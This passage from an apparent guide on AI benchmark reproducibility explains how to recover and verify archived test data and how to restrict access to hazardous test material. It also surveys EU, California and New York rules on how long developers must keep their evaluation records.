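| Settings | Can I compare this score with one from a different setup? |
| Document version | Did the developer correct the number later? |
| Archived copy | Where can I read the source if its address stops working? |
| Deposited outputs | Can I rescore the replies with a better grader? |

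Readers could use the document version to see, for example, why two authors cite different HealthBench Professional scores for GPT-6 Astra. An archived copy is useful even while the original is online, because developers move and edit system cards.

All this rarely fits in a sentence, so authors can put the details in a small text file, deposit it with the outputs and cite the deposit's version DOI. The sentence then needs only the score, the benchmark version, the model version and the DOI.

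Authors who cite somebody else's score often can't fill in every field, and they should write "not reported" where the source gives nothing. Readers then know that the information was missing in 2026 and won't spend time looking for it. If a model is only available through a company's API, readers can't check its file, so the dated version name and the test date are the best available evidence of which version was tested.

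### When the link is dead

A reader who finds a dead link can often recover the material. The steps below start with the sources that are easiest to verify.

1. **Try the identifier.** Look in the paper for a DOI, a commit hash or a Software Heritage identifier, and enter it on the official site. A failed search in DataCite's index isn't enough, because the DOI of a deleted item may still work. The page it leads to may explain the removal.
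2. **Search the archives.** Choose the snapshot closest to the date of the tests, which may be months before the paper appeared. Try the download links as well as the front page. For code, search Software Heritage for the repository's old address.
3. **Look for forks and mirrors.** A fork is a copy of a repository under another user's account. On GitHub it normally survives when the owner deletes the original, though a copyright takedown may remove both. Shared collections such as Inspect Evals may also have a version.
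4. **Write to people.** Ask the authors for the file itself and its checksum, since a new link may lead to a newer version. Then try researchers who later reported scores on the benchmark, because they must have had a copy.
5. **Check the copy.** Do this before running any code from it, since a stranger may have taken over the old account name.

If the paper gives a checksum or commit hash, it is easy to check that a copy matches the cited version. A fork that contains the cited commit has the same files at that commit, whoever owns the fork. Git's older hashing method, SHA-1, has a known weakness that a skilled attacker could exploit, so a SHA-256 checksum is better evidence when someone might have tampered with the files.

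Most older papers give neither, so the reader has to rely on indirect evidence. A good start is the number of items, which would have distinguished the repaired version of MATH-Hard from the old one, because the repaired version had far more algebra problems. The distribution of labels can also help. In RealToxicityPrompts, the number of toxic prompts shows whether a copy has the 2020 labels or those from the 2023 rescoring.

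A match between the copy and the examples quoted in the paper is usually weak evidence that the copy is unaltered. If someone has altered 5% of the items, ten randomly chosen examples will all match about 60% of the time. A hundred would all match only 0.6% of the time, but few papers print that many. Two matching copies from different people are stronger evidence, provided neither person got the file from the other.

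A dataset may be unfit to use even if the archived copy is perfect. If the owner withdrew it because people in it had never agreed to take part, recovering it repeats the original harm. A reader who only wants to check an old result can often use the saved outputs and scores instead.

### Restricted archives

A permanent public copy also helps people who would train on the items or misuse them. These two risks need different precautions because they come from different parts of a benchmark. A list of harmful requests usually contains little dangerous knowledge, but training on it can spoil the test. If a model complied with the requests, its replies may contain working instructions for fraud or more serious harm. The answer key to a test on pathogens carries both risks.

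Publishing verdicts is much less risky than publishing replies. A table showing that a model failed item 212 reveals nothing harmful, but it lets others compare models, find faulty items and recalculate totals. Benchmark makers can therefore publish the verdict for every item even when they restrict the items and replies. Hartmann and colleagues similarly released their Perspective scores without the texts.

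| Method | Protection against contamination | Protection against misuse | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gated deposit | Good against automatic collection | Moderate, depending on the checks | Approved users can leak it, and someone has to run the gate |
| Delayed release | Complete until release if nothing leaks | Good only for dangers that pass | Outsiders can't check the scores in the meantime |
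| Encrypted file | Good if the key isn't next to the file | Good while the key stays secret | Losing the key destroys the archive |
| Canary string | Weak, because developers have to cooperate | None | Copies may lack the string |

A **canary string** is a long random code that benchmark makers put in every file of a benchmark. AI developers can search their training data for it and remove any document that contains it. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), written for developers of the most advanced general-purpose AI models, gives "respecting canary strings" as one example of how to keep test data out of training, so developers can follow the Code by other means.

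In the best-known case, the files of BIG-bench, a large collection of tests for language models, carried a canary string. OpenAI still found parts of BIG-bench in GPT-4's training data and left the benchmark out of its results, according to the 2023 GPT-4 technical report. Either OpenAI hadn't filtered for the string or some copies lacked it. People leave the string out when they paste a question into a forum post or paraphrase it.

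A canary string can reveal contamination after a model is trained. If the model can complete the random code, it was almost certainly trained on a document that contained it, although that document may have been an article about canary strings. A model that can't complete the code may still have been trained on the benchmark items. Canary strings take almost no effort to add, so benchmark makers should use them, but not as the only protection.

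**Private items.** A gap between a model's scores on public items and comparable private ones is evidence of contamination. In its answers to authors' questions, NeurIPS (2026) lets them keep part of a test private if they describe that part in the paper and the public part is the main contribution. Suppose a model scores 85% on 200 public items and 75% on 200 private ones. The standard error of the difference is about 4 points, so the 10-point gap is probably real. With only 50 items in each part, the standard error is about 8 points, and the same gap could easily be due to chance.

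The makers can also publish the private file's checksum on the day they finish the file. If they release the file in 2030, anyone can confirm that they haven't changed the questions to suit the results. They should calculate one checksum for the whole file, because if they published one for each answer in a multiple-choice test, an outsider could calculate the checksums of A, B, C and D and see which one matched.

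NeurIPS permits restricted access to datasets only as an exception, when the restriction is necessary for the public good, as with sensitive medical data. The access procedure must also be open to a large section of the public, respond quickly and be guaranteed to last for many years. NeurIPS's model is PhysioNet, a medical data archive whose users learn how to handle data about people before they get access.

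These conditions suit a collection of jailbreak replies, where a short course and a signed agreement may be enough. They are less suitable for a test on making pathogens, because its makers may want to exclude much of the public entirely. A government institute or a laboratory may have to keep such a test, and a conference paper could then present only its public part.

If access to the material requires approval and the person who approves requests leaves, the data may be intact but nobody can get it. San Joaquin and colleagues recommend that a benchmark's named contact also handle access requests after the benchmark is deprecated.

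Delayed release works best when the material becomes less dangerous over time. For example, the details of a browser attack are much less useful to criminals after most users have installed the fix. A method for making a toxin stays dangerous, so delaying its release doesn't help.

Encryption lets a public archive hold a file that only some people can read. Some makers print the password next to the file, which keeps the text away from programs that collect web pages but won't stop a person who wants to read it. If the password is secret, someone has to keep it for as long as the archive lasts. The makers can divide it among three institutions so that any two can open the file together. If each has an independent 5% chance of losing its part, the chance of losing access is about 0.7%, compared with 5% for a single keeper.

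No study seems to have compared how well gated access, delayed release and encryption prevent contamination. For a typical refusal test, it is reasonable to publish the code, the grader, the verdicts and about half of the items, and to put the other items and all harmful replies in a gated deposit. This gives up some openness, but outsiders can still check most of the work.

### Legal duties to keep test records

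Developers hold far more test records than they publish, and some laws and official codes require them to keep part of this material.

In the EU, the most specific rules are in the Code of Practice. The European Commission describes it as a way for developers to demonstrate that they comply with the AI Act, and its commitments apply only to those that sign it. Signatories must keep a detailed description of each model's evaluations, including the results and strategies, for at least ten years after the model goes on the market, and give it to the EU's AI Office on request. They have to publish a summary of their report on the model only if this is necessary to assess or reduce the most serious risks, and they can leave out commercial secrets and anything that would weaken their safeguards.

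A developer could keep a thorough description of a test for ten years, delete the items and replies, and still meet this commitment. The Code also expects evaluations to be reproducible. A developer could show this by securely releasing enough data, code and documentation to the AI Office. That would preserve much more, but the Code gives it only as an example, alongside peer review and the use of public tools.

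Another chapter of the Code covers general documentation, such as a model's technical details and training data. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, signatories store this documentation for at least ten years, and both the AI Office and companies that build on the model can request it. Researchers and journalists have no right to request it.

The AI Act has changed since the Code appeared. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July, postpones the duties for high-risk AI systems and simplifies documentation for smaller companies. Citations of the Act should therefore give the date of the version used.

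California's duty is narrower. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the state's law on advanced AI, covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They may remove trade secrets and security details from the safety documents they have to publish, but they must then describe what they removed and why, as far as the reasons for removal allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years. The duty doesn't cover test outputs that were never part of such a document, and the law doesn't define when the five years begin.

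New York first passed a stronger rule. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) required large developers to record their tests and results in enough detail for third parties to replicate the procedure, and to keep these records while the model was in use and for five years afterwards. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that Governor Hochul signed the act in December 2025 but objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". On 27 March 2026 she signed amendments that brought the act into line with California's law.

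The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) repeals the original article, including the replication rule. From 1 January 2027, developers will have to keep only what they remove from published documents, still for five years.

| Rule | What developers must keep | For how long | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code, evaluations | Description of the tests, with results | At least 10 years after the model goes on the market | AI Office, on request |
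| EU Code, serious incidents | Relevant information about the incident | At least 5 years after the incident or the record, whichever is later | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities receive reports |
| California | Information removed from published safety documents | 5 years | No right of access for the public |
| New York, from January 2027 | Information removed from published safety documents | 5 years | No right of access for the public |
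| New York, original text | Tests and results in enough detail to replicate the procedure | While the model is in use, plus 5 years | No right of access for the public |

California and New York require large developers to publish summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk, along with the results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Developers can do this in a system card. Both states also receive confidential reports on safety incidents and on risks from models that developers use internally, but they exempt these reports from public-records requests. Outsiders therefore can't use these rules to obtain the underlying test records.

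Neither state's law specifies how long the published summaries must stay online. A developer could replace an old system card with a newer one, and the public might have only the copies that readers had archived. New York could close this gap without a new law, because the amended act lets its Department of Financial Services consider additional reporting and publication requirements.
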